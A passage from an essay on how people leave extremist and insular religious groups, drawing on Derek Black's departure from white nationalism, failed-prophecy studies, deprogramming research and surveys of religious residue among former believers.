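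Matthew Stevenson, an Orthodox Jewish student, and his friend Moshe Ash invited Black to Stevenson's weekly Shabbat dinners, the meals that begin the Jewish sabbath. In Fresh Air's *How A Rising Star Of White Nationalism Broke Free From The Movement*, Black recalls that she went for two years and that white nationalism never came up. Stevenson avoided the subject on purpose. He wanted her to know him as a person, so that when her family talked about Jews, she would realise they were talking about him.

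Allison Gornik, who shared a home with Stevenson, at first hid in her room during these dinners. She gradually got to know Black, and after a few weeks it seemed odd to her that they had never discussed Black's beliefs. She told VICE's *How to Talk Someone Out of White Nationalism* that she began by asking Black to explain them. Gornik did not know the arguments and had no evidence against them, only a feeling that they were wrong, so she asked why Black held each belief, what it was based on, how credible that source was, and whether Black had looked at the replies to it.

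They covered race and IQ, race and crime, whether America offers everyone equal opportunities, and the idea that immigration amounts to "white genocide". Black would send an article by a writer she trusted, and Gornik would read it and look for problems. Gornik emailed back studies, and each of them took a few days before they talked. Gornik also went through the videos of Jared Taylor, a prominent white nationalist, and noted the time of each error. Crime was the easier subject, because there is good evidence that American courts punish black defendants more harshly for the same offences. IQ took the longest. White nationalists like to cite adoption studies, in which children's scores still correlate with those of their biological parents. Gornik replied with an analysis of more than 17,000 adopted children, which found large gains among those who had moved from poorer to richer families.

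Black conceded the argument gradually. She wanted to be someone who followed the evidence, so if two per cent of her case failed, she dropped that two per cent and thought the rest was now stronger. Gornik observed that a person can only do this for so long before most of the arguments are gone. Some of the evidence concerned harm. A passage from the journalist Eli Saslow's book about Black, quoted in LitCharts' *Allison Gornik Quotes in Rising Out of Hatred*, describes studies in which prejudice damaged the health of minority victims but produced no physical response in white people. These studies made Black wonder whether white people were really the victims of discrimination, as she had always said.

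By then Gornik and Black were a couple. According to The New York Review of Books, Black hoped to get away from the conflict by studying medieval history at graduate school, but Gornik insisted on a public statement. In July 2013 Black, then 24, sent one to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups. The center's *Activist Son of Key Racist Leader Renounces White Nationalism* (2013) quotes her as calling the movement's arguments "principally flawed" and apologising for her activism. Saslow told Auping (2018) that the whole change was a tortured process of two or three years.

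### What friendship did and what argument did

Black (2024) writes in *I Was a White Nationalist* that she could have those conversations only because the other person already mattered to her. People had told her before that racism was wrong, but being told that she was hurting people she loved made her willing to consider evidence that had been available all along. Her speaking agency, Authors Unbound, summarises her general view as being that people change when they come to feel responsible for more people, and that this happens before they admit to being wrong.

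Friendship alone probably would not have been enough. Black grew up in a part of Florida with a large Jewish population, and her parents worked with people of many backgrounds. She told New Jersey Jewish News that this had strengthened their prejudices, because they could tell critics that they knew the people they talked about. She reconciled her college friendships with her beliefs by deciding that race predicted things about large groups but not about individuals, so she could like Stevenson and remain a white nationalist. She could have kept reasoning this way for years. Gornik's studies provided evidence against the claim about large groups, which dinners with friends could not have refuted.

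The effect of the arguments also depended on who made them. When Black was ten, she explained on television that people were angry with her family because they did not understand it. She could dismiss any critic this way, much as Ruth could with the elders' warning. But the person she argued with for months at college, evidently Gornik, eventually could state Black's beliefs as well as Black could. After that, Black writes, she could no longer tell herself that her critic had misunderstood. An outsider can earn this credibility without being especially kind, though few people would argue for that long with somebody they did not care about.

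In PBS's *They Were the Poster Child for the KKK* (2024), Black says that she had no facts left to support her beliefs and did not want to hurt her new friends, but still did not want to condemn her family. She took this to mean that her beliefs had rested more on love and loyalty than on evidence. Another reading is that she had to decide both what was true and which side she was on, and that Gornik's studies could settle only what was true.

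Black also gives some credit to the students who shunned her. She told PBS that their protests made her feel she had to answer for the fear she was causing. At the time, Gornik worried that hostile posts on the student forum would instead put Black on the defensive. Both effects are plausible, and no one can know how those two years would have gone without the protests. Stevenson has warned against treating his dinners as a method that always works. In a discussion published by Goldman Sachs, he said that the message is not that you should invite people over and all will be well.

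Black was in some ways an unusual believer, because she prided herself on following evidence and lived for years among people willing to spend their evenings on her. Jacobin's *How Adrianne Black Broke With America's Far Right* (2025) points out that fellow students who barely knew her took on the job of changing her, rather than the state or organised anti-fascists. None of Gould's twelve interviewees described anything like Gornik's reading list.

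### Relatives, partners, former members and forums

Relatives have the worst record in these studies, and most of the failed attempts in the RAND cases involved family members. This may be because the group has taught its recruits to expect their parents' alarm. But relatives probably also try earliest and most often, which would lead to more failures even if they were as effective as other outsiders. Without knowing how many attempts each made, we cannot tell whether relatives are less effective.

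Few people in the other interviews had a partner as influential as Gornik. Ten of Gould's twelve interviewees had found healthy relationships, eight of them with people who had never been in the movement, but only after leaving. By then, a new partner is a reason to stay out rather than a reason to leave.

Former members often help one another, and many take it up as a vocation. In the RAND cases, 20 people had left an organisation and also changed psychologically and socially, and 12 of them were working to bring others out. One of Gould's interviewees said she could talk about anything with anyone at Life After Hate, an organisation for people leaving white supremacy. Former members are less likely to reach someone like Ruth before she leaves, because her congregation has specifically warned her about apostates.

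The research on former Jehovah's Witnesses concerns this later period, so it covers how outsiders console people who have left, not how they lead people to doubt. The organisation expels members for breaking its rules or voicing disagreement, and loyal relatives then usually cut off contact. Ransom, Monk and Heim (2021), in *Grieving the Living*, interviewed six former Witnesses and suggest that new connections, including online ones, may reduce the harm this loss of contact does to mental health. Ransom (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses*, surveyed former Witnesses to see whether those who joined online support groups had higher self-esteem and had gone further in forming a new identity, and found only partial support for this. Because the thesis surveyed people only once, it could not establish whether the groups raised people's self-esteem or whether more confident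 people joined them.

Conspiracy movements also have forums, but members of the best known, r/QAnonCasualties on Reddit, are mostly relatives and friends of believers in QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024) found that members mostly posted to vent their frustration, and that others replied with sympathy and similar stories. The few success stories greatly encouraged them. In a related group on the chat platform Discord, members practised ways of talking to a believer. The forum therefore supports people who might help a believer, and they may need that support to keep up an invitation for two years, as Stevenson did.

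How people leave online movements is less clear. *The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online* (2021) suggests that members may drift away when the ideology's explanations stop satisfying them, and that critics who argue back may cause this. This is a reasonable guess, made at the end of a study about how people are drawn in. The paper adds that the process is more complicated when the member also has relationships offline.

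### Leaving alone, and staying without belief

Some people revise their beliefs mostly by themselves. One of Harris's interviewees, a man from a strict religious group, became disillusioned over other matters and started to re-examine his life and then his religion. When he looked into the group's chronology, his faith in the organisation "completely fell apart". He put his objections to the organisation and got no meaningful answer. No outside friend appears in his account. He presumably relied on something someone had written, but he does not seem to have needed anyone to win his trust first. He said he afterwards became obsessed with the subject and severely depressed.

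Another interviewee, who had no friends outside the group and nobody to go to, packed a small bag one morning and walked out without knowing where to sleep that night. This case shows that a member can leave without an outside relationship, but we learn little from it about what happened to the person's beliefs. Harris found that those who could prepare, by saving money or making friends elsewhere, had an easier time.

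In *The Effect of New Religious Movement Affiliation and Disaffiliation on Reflexivity*, a study of 23 former members, 12 had always looked to other people for direction and became more independent after leaving. Relying on a new friend to think for them would have repeated the habit that made the group attractive.

Other people lose their beliefs and stay, as some of Cottee's interviewees did. Former Jehovah's Witnesses call such a person "physically in, mentally out", and one whom Ransom interviewed spoke of "this double personality thing". The anthropologist Ayala Fader's book *Hidden Heretics* (2020) describes ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York who no longer believe but keep up religious practice, largely for the sake of their families, and who find one another online. The people who shared their doubts were often other insiders. If members of Ruth's congregation report one another's doubts,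 several of them could silently share her suspicions, though she assumes that nobody does.

Hidden doubters have already revised their beliefs, so a spare room or a job would be more use to them than another argument.

People raised inside a group tend to have the fewest such resources. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) describes Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn's interviews with former members born into new religions. Many had put off leaving because it meant breaking with their parents, and many struggled afterwards with work, dating and college. Few had turned to exit counsellors or deprogrammers, and most still belonged to some religion. Black, too, says every relationship she had before she was 21 came from the movement. College gave her a ready-made group of people outside it, which a member who marries young and works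 for a fellow believer may never get.

### What such interviews cannot show

All of these accounts come from memory, and people who change their minds tend to revise their memories too. The sociologists Snow and Machalek hold that converts rewrite their life stories to fit their new beliefs, and Gould applies this theory to people who leave as well. On that view, a former white supremacist has good reason to remember a Jewish doctor's kindness as a turning point, whatever it meant to him at the time. Similarly, one of the strategies in Harris's model is to interpret events as support for the decision to leave. Gould sent each interviewee a timeline to check, but this only catches mistakes about what they had said.

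Accounts of Black's story differ slightly. Black writes in her 2024 essay that other people exposed her at college. The host of Fresh Air, drawing on Saslow's book, said that Black had left a magazine in the gym so that people would find out. According to New Jersey Jewish News, some students befriended her "instead of" shunning her, while Black remembers plenty of both. These versions are not hard to reconcile, but they differ slightly on who started the change. Black has also spent years giving talks about how people change, and people who tell a story that often are likely to settle on one lesson.

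The way researchers find people makes this worse. RAND recruited through Parents for Peace and Beyond Barriers, two organisations that help people leave extremism. Gould found former white supremacists through media reports, asked them for further names, and contacted exit programmes; eleven of the twelve participants were doing anti-racist or intervention work. Harris used personal contacts, support organisations and well-known former members. Someone who works for an organisation that helps people leave will probably think that help matters. Chryssides argues in *Moving Out* that the vocal, hostile former member is only one type among several. People who quietly lost interest are unlikely to be recruited in these ways.

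*Switching Sides* (Furches, 2026) derives six stages of leaving Christianity from 35 autobiographical accounts. It defines the change as moving from a public Christian identity to a public atheist one, so it excludes people who keep their doubts hidden.

The most serious gap is still the lack of data on people who had an outside friend and stayed; RAND deliberately excluded anyone still active. Suppose 100 of a group's 1,000 members leave, and 70 of those 100 had a close friend outside. Whether that is strong evidence that friends help depends on how many of the 900 who stayed also had one.

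| Stayers with an outside friend | Share who left, among members with a friend | Share who left, among members without |
|---|---|---|
| 270 of 900 | 70 of 340, or 21% | 30 of 660, or 5% |
| 630 of 900 | 70 of 700, or 10% | 30 of 300, or 10% |
| 810 of 900 | 70 of 880, or 8% | 30 of 120, or 25% |

Interviews with the 100 leavers would sound the same in all three cases. Some of Gould's interviewees had friends or lovers from the groups they hated and carried on anyway. This suggests that the missing number is not small, especially since these interviewees are only the ones who eventually left.

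Even the top row would not prove that the friends caused anyone to leave. A member who has started to doubt may look for friends outside, or simply stop avoiding them. The man whose leaders offered him Bible study made his friends at work after the group had let him down. They may have helped him leave, or he may have made friends because he was already leaving.

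## Whether the company people keep decides what they come to believe

Researchers can't learn from interviews with people who left how many others had a friend outside and stayed. A fairer test would take people who held the same belief and met the same reason to doubt it, and compare those who had fellow believers around them with those who didn't. Researchers have come closest to this by watching groups whose prophecy failed, and by comparing former members who left on their own initiative with those whom others brought out.

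### The flood that did not come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. Based on these messages, she predicted in 1954 that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would collect her followers first. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. Their 1956 book about the group, *When Prophecy Fails*, helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions.

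*When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) lists the five conditions under which the psychologists argued that a failed prophecy can strengthen belief. The believer must be convinced enough to act, and must have taken steps that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and the believer must see that it has failed. The believer must also have support from other believers. The psychologists expected someone who faces the failure alone to give up, but someone with other believers can hold on, and may look for recruits because each new one makes the belief seem more likely to be true.

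In outline, the book says that Martin announced that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. It reports that the followers in her house accepted this and took the news to the press, which they had mostly avoided until then, and that other followers, many of them students who had gone home to their families for Christmas, were more likely to lose their faith.

### What the researchers' notes show

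Thomas Kelly, a political scientist who shares his name with the philosopher of evidence, re-examined the case using Festinger's papers, some of them newly unsealed. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) concludes that the original book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. It sent announcements to editors, and a UFO magazine printed one. It also planned a book and pressed visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the elect. The group broke up soon after the flood date. In 1955 Martin told another UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades under another name. Her later followers filled 24 volumes with her messages, none of which defends the prophecy or the explanation for its failure.

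One of the book's examples of lasting faith also seems to be invented. The book describes a believer called Mark who kept a sealed box of Martin's prophecies and would not break the seal, even to get his own papers out. According to the researchers' notes, a paid observer had the box, and Riecken had sealed it.

Riecken also helped bring about the scene that made the study famous. Martin called him Brother Henry and had told him that he was God's favourite son. When no saucer came, he mocked her first explanation and left the house, and Martin wept and begged the group to stay together. Outside, Riecken told Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two leading followers, that he was struggling with his faith. Laughead replied that he could not let himself doubt: "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge." Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin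 brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

This episode is hard to use as evidence of what believers do for one another because a psychologist set it off. It still suggests that company mattered that night, since Martin despaired when a man she revered seemed to doubt and recovered when he stopped.

The observers had been reinforcing the group's beliefs for weeks before that. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, they and the authors made up about a third of the membership. One observer, Liz Williams, introduced herself with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took her arrival and that of a second observer as independent confirmation of the prophecy, but both worked for the same research project. Ruth would make the same mistake if she counted sixty people repeating the elders as sixty witnesses.

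### Together and alone

Kelly does not compare the followers who waited together with those who waited alone, but the article quotes figures from the original book that make that comparison look weak. Of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan, the psychologists classed eight as heavily committed, seven as somewhat doubtful and eighteen as hardly members at all. Laughead and his wife Lillian, who led the Michigan meetings, spent the night at Martin's house. The people who stayed at home had presumably believed less to begin with, and might have given up their beliefs just as quickly among other believers.

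Some followers who had company also gave up. A new follower, called Manya in the book, went out for a drink with her boyfriend after an early disappointment and never came back. Soon after Christmas, at a house where Martin and others had gone to avoid the police, a young follower said that the younger people felt let down.

It is also unclear whether the members lost their beliefs first or lost one another first. The psychologists blamed the group's collapse on outside trouble. Martin feared that the authorities would commit her to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads faced a court case over Charles's sanity. If that trouble scattered the members and their belief then faded, this would support the theory that company shapes belief. The best evidence against this reading comes from Christmas Day, when a core of the group was still together but an observer found nobody in charge and saw no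 recruiting. The members there were still waiting for a sign, though, so they had not quite given up.

The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones defends dissonance theory against its critics in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). He argues that Festinger never predicted that belief would always intensify or last forever, and that thousands of later experiments support the theory in other ways. In one of them, Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God became more convinced of his divinity. His argument defends the theory well but does little to support the case study. It also leaves open whether company affects belief, because an experiment like this can show that a threat hardens belief without comparing people who have social support with people who don't.

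Another reply is that Martin's followers kept more of their beliefs than Kelly allows. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. In May 1955 the Laugheads and their eldest daughter waited for another saucer, which a medium from Detroit had predicted. Kelly answers that the psychologists' own standard was belief in the particular prophecy. They did not expect the Millerites, who had predicted Christ's return in 1844, to abandon Christianity when he failed to appear.

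Kelly is right about the standard, although "recanted" seems too strong for what Martin did. Saying that she had never expected a physical rescue sounds more like rewriting the past than admitting a mistake. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted, which is the kind of reinterpretation Festinger would have expected. They dropped the date, which almost nobody else believed in, but kept their belief in alien messages, which was shared by a subculture with magazines and discussion groups. That fits the idea that company sustains belief, but a simpler explanation is that a predicted date can pass, whereas no particular day can refute the existence of aliens.

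### Shelters in four states

Balch and colleagues studied a group that makes a better comparison. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small breakaway Baha'i sect and predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in Montana, Wyoming, Colorado and Arkansas planned to enter fallout shelters. The researchers had Jensen's permission to take part, sat in the shelters with his followers, and interviewed 41 of them over the next six months.

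Six months after the date, the researchers could find only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in Jensen. Elsewhere, nearly all his followers had left him. The whole Arkansas group had rejected his teachings, and only three believers remained in Colorado and perhaps two in Wyoming.

The Missoula believers lived near Jensen and had close friends in the sect, which may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. Some of the Missoula believers had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him when the expected war began, and people that committed are probably harder to discourage. The Colorado and Arkansas groups formed only in 1978, when Jensen toured several states trying to win over the followers of another Baha'i leader. Those converts had had less time to become attached to him and may have had a previous leader to go back to.

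The believers in Arkansas also had one another, and all of them left. If people decide what to believe by looking at those around them, a small group can talk itself out of a belief as easily as it can keep one going. That would explain why almost everybody stayed in one place and almost everybody left in the others, but so would a difference in how strongly each group believed at the start.

Even in Missoula, fellowship did little to keep spirits up. In the community shelter, 5:55 passed and nobody mentioned it. That evening a large party went out to a restaurant and ate mostly in silence, and it was after midnight before the shelter manager asked a few people what they made of it. Members then quarrelled and gossiped. About 80 people had come to the feast on the eve of the predicted war, but 36 came to the next feast, in May, and 11 came to a feast in September. Jensen urged members to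 go out and teach and offered them copies of his book to distribute, but nobody took any. Some members who had seemed to be true believers now said they had always been sceptical.

Balch and colleagues think the outcome depended mainly on how quickly somebody explained the failure. Jensen had made no plan for reaching his followers, and his explanations spread slowly by word of mouth. They contrast his group with the Church of the True Word, a Christian sect that Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied in the early 1960s. Its members also went underground to await a nuclear attack, but an intercom linked their shelters, so leaders could deal with doubts as they came up. Of the 135 people who went in, 103 stayed for 42 days. They came out saying God had been testing them, and their faith was firm in follow-up interviews.

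If the elders had an excuse ready, Ruth would likewise keep most of her confidence in the doctrine after a failed prediction. Being with other puzzled people would not help her much unless one of them had something to tell her.

According to Kelly, the True Word study found neither lasting conviction nor new recruiting. *When The Bombs Drop* describes the study as finding lasting conviction but no new recruiting. Hardyck and Braden suggested that a close-knit group reassures its members so much that they don't need converts. If so, strong support may sustain a belief without leading members to recruit, and a burst of missionary work would be the wrong evidence to look for.

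Groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than groups that don't. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this has misled scholars of religion, and that the most common outcome in the published cases is that the group ends. Groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, survive more often than those that rely on a leader's private revelations. Unlike Martin's followers, who had only Martin to rely on, Jensen's followers had a century of Baha'i teaching to fall back on, and by the summer they were talking less about the war and more about living by Baha'i principles.

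So the original comparison between isolated and grouped believers should carry very little weight. The True Word and Missoula cases still make it plausible that fellow believers can help someone keep a refuted belief for weeks or months, especially when they quickly offer an explanation. But people in these cases weren't randomly assigned to have company, so some of the difference probably comes from who chose to be there.

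### Leaving with a helper

The company people keep may also shape what they come to believe about the group after they leave. The comparison here is between people who left on their own and those who left through deprogramming or counselling.

Deprogramming began in the United States in the early 1970s. Parents paid a deprogrammer, often several thousand dollars, to seize an adult child who had joined a group and hold them in a house or motel room. For days, the deprogrammer and former members attacked the group's teachings and leader, and would not let the person go until he or she seemed to give in. Many of the people held this way then spent some weeks with other former members, partly so that they would not go back.

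Courts eventually made deprogramming too risky. Prosecutors charged some deprogrammers with kidnapping, and in 1995 a jury awarded nearly five million dollars in damages to Jason Scott, who had escaped by pretending to be convinced. The jury held the Cult Awareness Network partly responsible, and the organisation went bankrupt. By then most practitioners had moved to exit counselling, in which the family arranges a meeting with the member's consent and anyone can leave.

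Abductions went on for longer in Japan. Relatives of Toru Goto, a member of the Unification Church, confined him for over twelve years, until 2008, and he was still a believer when he came out. His case is extreme, but it is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that people come to believe what those around them believe. Being held captive had given him good reason not to trust the people around him.

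Three American sociological studies from the 1980s looked at how former members viewed the groups they had left. In a study published in 1981, Trudy Solomon surveyed 100 former members of the Unification Church and found that those who had been in contact with deprogrammers and other anti-cult helpers were more likely to say the church had brainwashed them. In 1984 Stuart Wright reported on 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial movements. When asked how they now felt, 67% said they were wiser for the experience, and 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them. In 1986 James Lewis compared 154 former members of various groups by how they had left. Those who had left without counselling were the least hostile to their old group, those who had accepted voluntary counselling were more hostile, and those whom deprogrammers had taken by force were the most hostile.

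Helpers may have taught people to describe their past as brainwashing. If so, people's new company supplied a replacement belief, as CREST's article on cult careers also suggests. But the same pattern could appear even if helpers had no influence. Suppose a group treated 60 of its 200 former members very badly, and all 60 of them, but nobody else, call it brainwashing. If 40 of those 60 later see a counsellor, along with 20 of the other 140, then 67% of the people who saw a counsellor will say "brainwashing", compared with 14% of those who did not, although no counsellor changed anyone's mind.

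Selection is also a problem with deprogramming, even though its subjects did not ask for help. Their parents chose to have them deprogrammed, perhaps when the group looked most alarming. When a deprogramming failed, the member usually went back to the group and so could not appear in a survey of former members. The surveys therefore covered mainly people who had accepted what the deprogrammers told them.

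Even so, influence probably explains part of the difference. Someone who leaves after two years of growing boredom already has a reason, but someone whose parents forced them to leave needs to explain both why they stayed and why they now agree with their parents, and "brainwashing" explains both. We can't tell from this whether the word was accurate. A counsellor might teach a former member to see manipulation that never happened, or give her a name for something she had noticed but could not describe.

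People who leave without such help may also change less than their families expect. *Joining and leaving a new religious movement* (Buxant and Saroglou, 2007) reports interviews with 20 Belgians who had left new or contested religious groups without deprogramming or counselling, on average eight years earlier. They were still strong believers and strongly inclined to spirituality. On average they remembered a less secure childhood bond with their parents than current members did, so leavers and stayers may differ in more than the company they keep. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and some of the volunteers had answered notices on websites for victims of cults.

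### Friends who bring people in

Friends can bring people into closed communities as well as help them leave. In the early 1960s, John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed a small Californian branch of what became the Unification Church. In 1965 they described conversion largely as coming to share one's friends' opinions. Newcomers tended to join if they grew close to members and had few ties elsewhere, but not if they had friends or relatives nearby who objected.

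Jensen's sect grew in the same way. Balch and colleagues report that it recruited almost entirely through friends and family, who invited people to a series of evening talks in a member's home. Most people who attended the whole series seem to have become believers. Stark and William Bainbridge reported in 1980 that, in the records of Mormon missionaries, about one in a thousand calls at a stranger's door led to a conversion, compared with about half of the meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

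That gap exaggerates what friendship does, because people invite the friends who already seem interested. Still, the resemblance to Matthew Stevenson's dinners is uncomfortable. Both he and Jensen's followers invited someone into their home week after week, and in both cases the guest came to trust the hosts and then took seriously things she would have dismissed from a stranger. Friendship makes people more willing to listen to a view in much the same way whether the view is true or false. To distinguish the two cases, we have to ask other questions, such as whether the guest was free to hear objections and could disagree without losing the friends.

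### Voluntary programmes and messages from strangers

Exit programmes try to provide some of this company. EXIT-Deutschland, which has helped German neo-Nazis leave the movement since 2000, offers practical help and long conversations about the ideology. By its own count, only about 3% of its clients go back. But its clients come forward because they already want to leave, so many would presumably have stayed out anyway. Without a similar group of people who asked for help and did not get it, nobody can say how much difference the programme makes. It may help most during the lonely period after leaving, which Gould's interviewees thought drove people back.

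The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, approached people who had not asked for help. In a project called Counter Conversations, former extremists and other trained volunteers sent private Facebook messages to users whose activity suggested extremist sympathies. Many never answered. In its 2018 report, the institute found signs of a change in outlook in only a small share of the longer exchanges. It had no comparison group, so it could not tell whether those people would have changed without a message.

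Writing to someone might be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds, since it takes far less effort than two years of dinners. But a friendlier tone after a dozen messages is weak evidence of a changed belief, and the people who replied were probably the ones most open to doubt. If a former member of her congregation wrote to Ruth, she might wonder whether the elders had sent the message to test her.

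## What remains after people leave

If Ruth does leave, she will probably keep some of the congregation's beliefs and habits. Residue means beliefs, values, feelings or habits from a group that persist after a person has left it. The Belgian leavers whom Buxant and Saroglou interviewed were still strong believers eight years later, and Ali Millar, long after leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses, mistook a news report for the start of the Great Tribulation. Psychologists have looked for residue mainly in large surveys of formerly religious people, and sociologists have looked for it in long interviews with former white supremacists.

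### Between believers and the never religious

The surveys compare people who are religious now, people who used to be, and people who never were. If leaving removed every trace of religion, former believers should resemble people who never believed. Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues tested this in three studies in *Religious residue* (2021). The first covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom had once been religious. They answered questions about their religious beliefs and practices, their attitudes towards God, how helpful they considered themselves, and whether they would rather everyone in a group did well or they themselves came out ahead. In all three places, current believers tended to score highest and never-religious people lowest, with former believers in between.

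People may describe themselves as more generous than they are, so the second study, of 1,626 people in the same places, also tested their behavior. Participants could give part of their payment to Save the Children and offer between five and fifteen minutes for an extra survey. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. Former believers gave more money than never-religious people and less than current believers. Among those who offered any time, current believers offered more than everyone else, and former believers did not stand out from never-religious people. Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, points out that participants had to state their religious identity first, which might have made those with a religious past think of charity just before they were asked for money. Van Tongeren thinks this unlikely because participants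 answered so many other questions.

The third study used yearly surveys of 31,604 New Zealanders. Volunteers who lost their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. But most volunteers probably continue from one year to the next whether or not they lose their faith, and we can't tell from this result whether religion had led them to start.

*Can't Escape Hell* (Casper, Swanson and colleagues, 2023) examined belief in hell and the devil, which people leaving a religion might be keen to discard. It surveyed 925 people in the United States and Britain, split almost evenly between current believers, former believers and people who had never been religious. On a scale of negative religious beliefs, current believers averaged 3.42, former believers 2.07 and never-religious people 1.87. Former believers scored only slightly higher than never-religious people, by about 0.23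 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ), and about 1.5 standard deviations lower than current believers. A randomly chosen former believer would score higher than a randomly chosen never-religious person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that traces of these beliefs survived even among former believers who no longer believed in God. It also reports that people with more of these beliefs were more superstitious, more likely to see patterns that were not there, and more likely to do things that religion forbids. The last result is puzzling, because one would expect a lingering fear of hell to make people more careful.

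These surveys count anyone who has stopped identifying as religious as a "former believer", so it matters whether they also check for belief in God. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which helped fund several of these studies, a 2014 Pew survey found that around half of Americans with no religion were fairly or absolutely certain that God exists. The sociologist Philip Schwadel found that such people tend to share the policy preferences of religious Americans, as Gayman (2026) reports in *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans*. Some of what looks like residue may therefore be ordinary belief held by people who gave up a religious label or congregation without revising much else.

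### Values kept and values dropped

*The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) used a survey that followed American teenagers for ten or eleven years, into their twenties. The survey measured ten values from a standard list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People who had left religion were closer to believers on security, conformity and tradition than people who had never belonged were. This pattern was strongest among those who had left evangelical Protestant churches. Schwadel suggests that evangelicals take part more and hear more of their religion's message, so they would keep more of its values after leaving.

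How much remains seems to depend heavily on what researchers measure, and a middle position can be close to either end. In The Conversation, two of the researchers write that former believers' morals and values are more like those of religious Americans than those of other nonreligious Americans. In the journal article's summary, the claim is only that former believers are closer to the religious than the never religious are, which would be true even if they had moved nine-tenths of the way toward the never religious. On the scale of beliefs about hell, they were about seven-eighths of the way from current believers to never-religious people.

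Former believers had moved away from religion altogether on some values. Gayman (2021) reports in *‘Residue effect’* that they were more likely than never-religious people to endorse self-direction, hedonism and achievement. Schwadel and colleagues speculate that people enjoy these freedoms more when a religion used to restrict them.

*Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples totaling 11,017 people and finds no sign that former believers stay conservative. In the two samples that followed young people over time, former believers' politics matched those of people who had never been religious. In the pooled adult samples, former believers were slightly more liberal than people who had never been religious. In one of the long-running samples, which measured both religion and politics repeatedly, people tended to leave religion first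 and become more liberal afterwards (Petrova, 2025, *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*). Another study found that former Christians were to the left of lifelong nonbelievers, especially if they saw conservative Christians as a threat (described in Petrova, 2026, *Former Christians express more progressive political views than lifelong nonbelievers*).

Someone who overshoots in this way is still reacting to the old group. But a survey that measures only similarity to believers would show no residue in that person, and averages can hide the reaction completely. Suppose never-religious people average 4 on a scale of deference to authority. If half the former believers score 6 because they kept the habit of deferring, and the other half score 2 because they now resent anyone in charge, former believers will also average 4, and the survey will show no difference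 even though religion affected all of them.

Todd, Watanabe and Blackburn (2026), in *Examining the Religious Residue Among Racial-Ethnically Diverse Sexual Minorities*, surveyed 2,967 gay, lesbian, bisexual and other non-heterosexual Americans. They found little evidence that former believers fell between current believers and people who had never been religious, as they would if religion left a residue. Conflict between religion and sexual identity helped explain the differences they found. Perhaps people whose religion condemned them have more reason to discard it thoroughly.

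*Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a conference poster on 1,304 American adults, found no religious residue in former believers on either of two measures. The result for cooperative morality is uninformative because even current believers did not differ from people who had never been religious, so there was no difference for former believers to retain. The result for spiritual well-being counts more directly against the idea of residue, since current believers did differ from the never religious, while former believers resembled them. The poster's most useful figure may be that only 20% of the former believers said they had ever been deeply committed, which makes the sample a poor guide to what people retain after leaving an insular community.

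### Whether leavers were different all along

Even where former believers fall in the middle, they may have been there before they left. The table gives two histories that would produce the same result in a hypothetical survey that scores people on helpfulness at age 28.

| | Stayed religious | Left religion | Never religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers changed: score at 16 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Leavers changed: score at 28 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
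| Nobody changed: score at 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nobody changed: score at 28 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

In the first history, leavers lost only some of their helpfulness. In the second, the teenagers who left were already less helpful, and leaving didn't change that. Leavers still score higher on helpfulness than never-religious people, but that might be because of their parents, who could have raised helpful children without religion.

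A survey of these people taken only at 28 could not distinguish between the histories. Following the same people over time helps if researchers record who left and also measure the trait before and after the exit. Even then, something else could have caused both changes. For example, moving to a new town for college may cause a student to lose both her faith and her habit of volunteering.

The same doubt applies to people who join a religion as they grow up. In Schwadel's data, they valued security even more than people who had been religious throughout. Schwadel told Gayman that they may have learned this from their new religion or chosen religion because they already valued security.

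Researchers who cannot run an experiment can specify the one they would have run and choose comparisons that imitate it. Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target Trial Emulation Shows That Supported Causal Effects of Religious Attendance*, using New Zealand data on attending services and well-being, and concluded that attendance affects only some aspects of well-being. A study of leaving could use the same method, but it would need to compare people who left with similar people who stayed, and these may be hard to find in a group that only unusual members leave.

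### Former white supremacists

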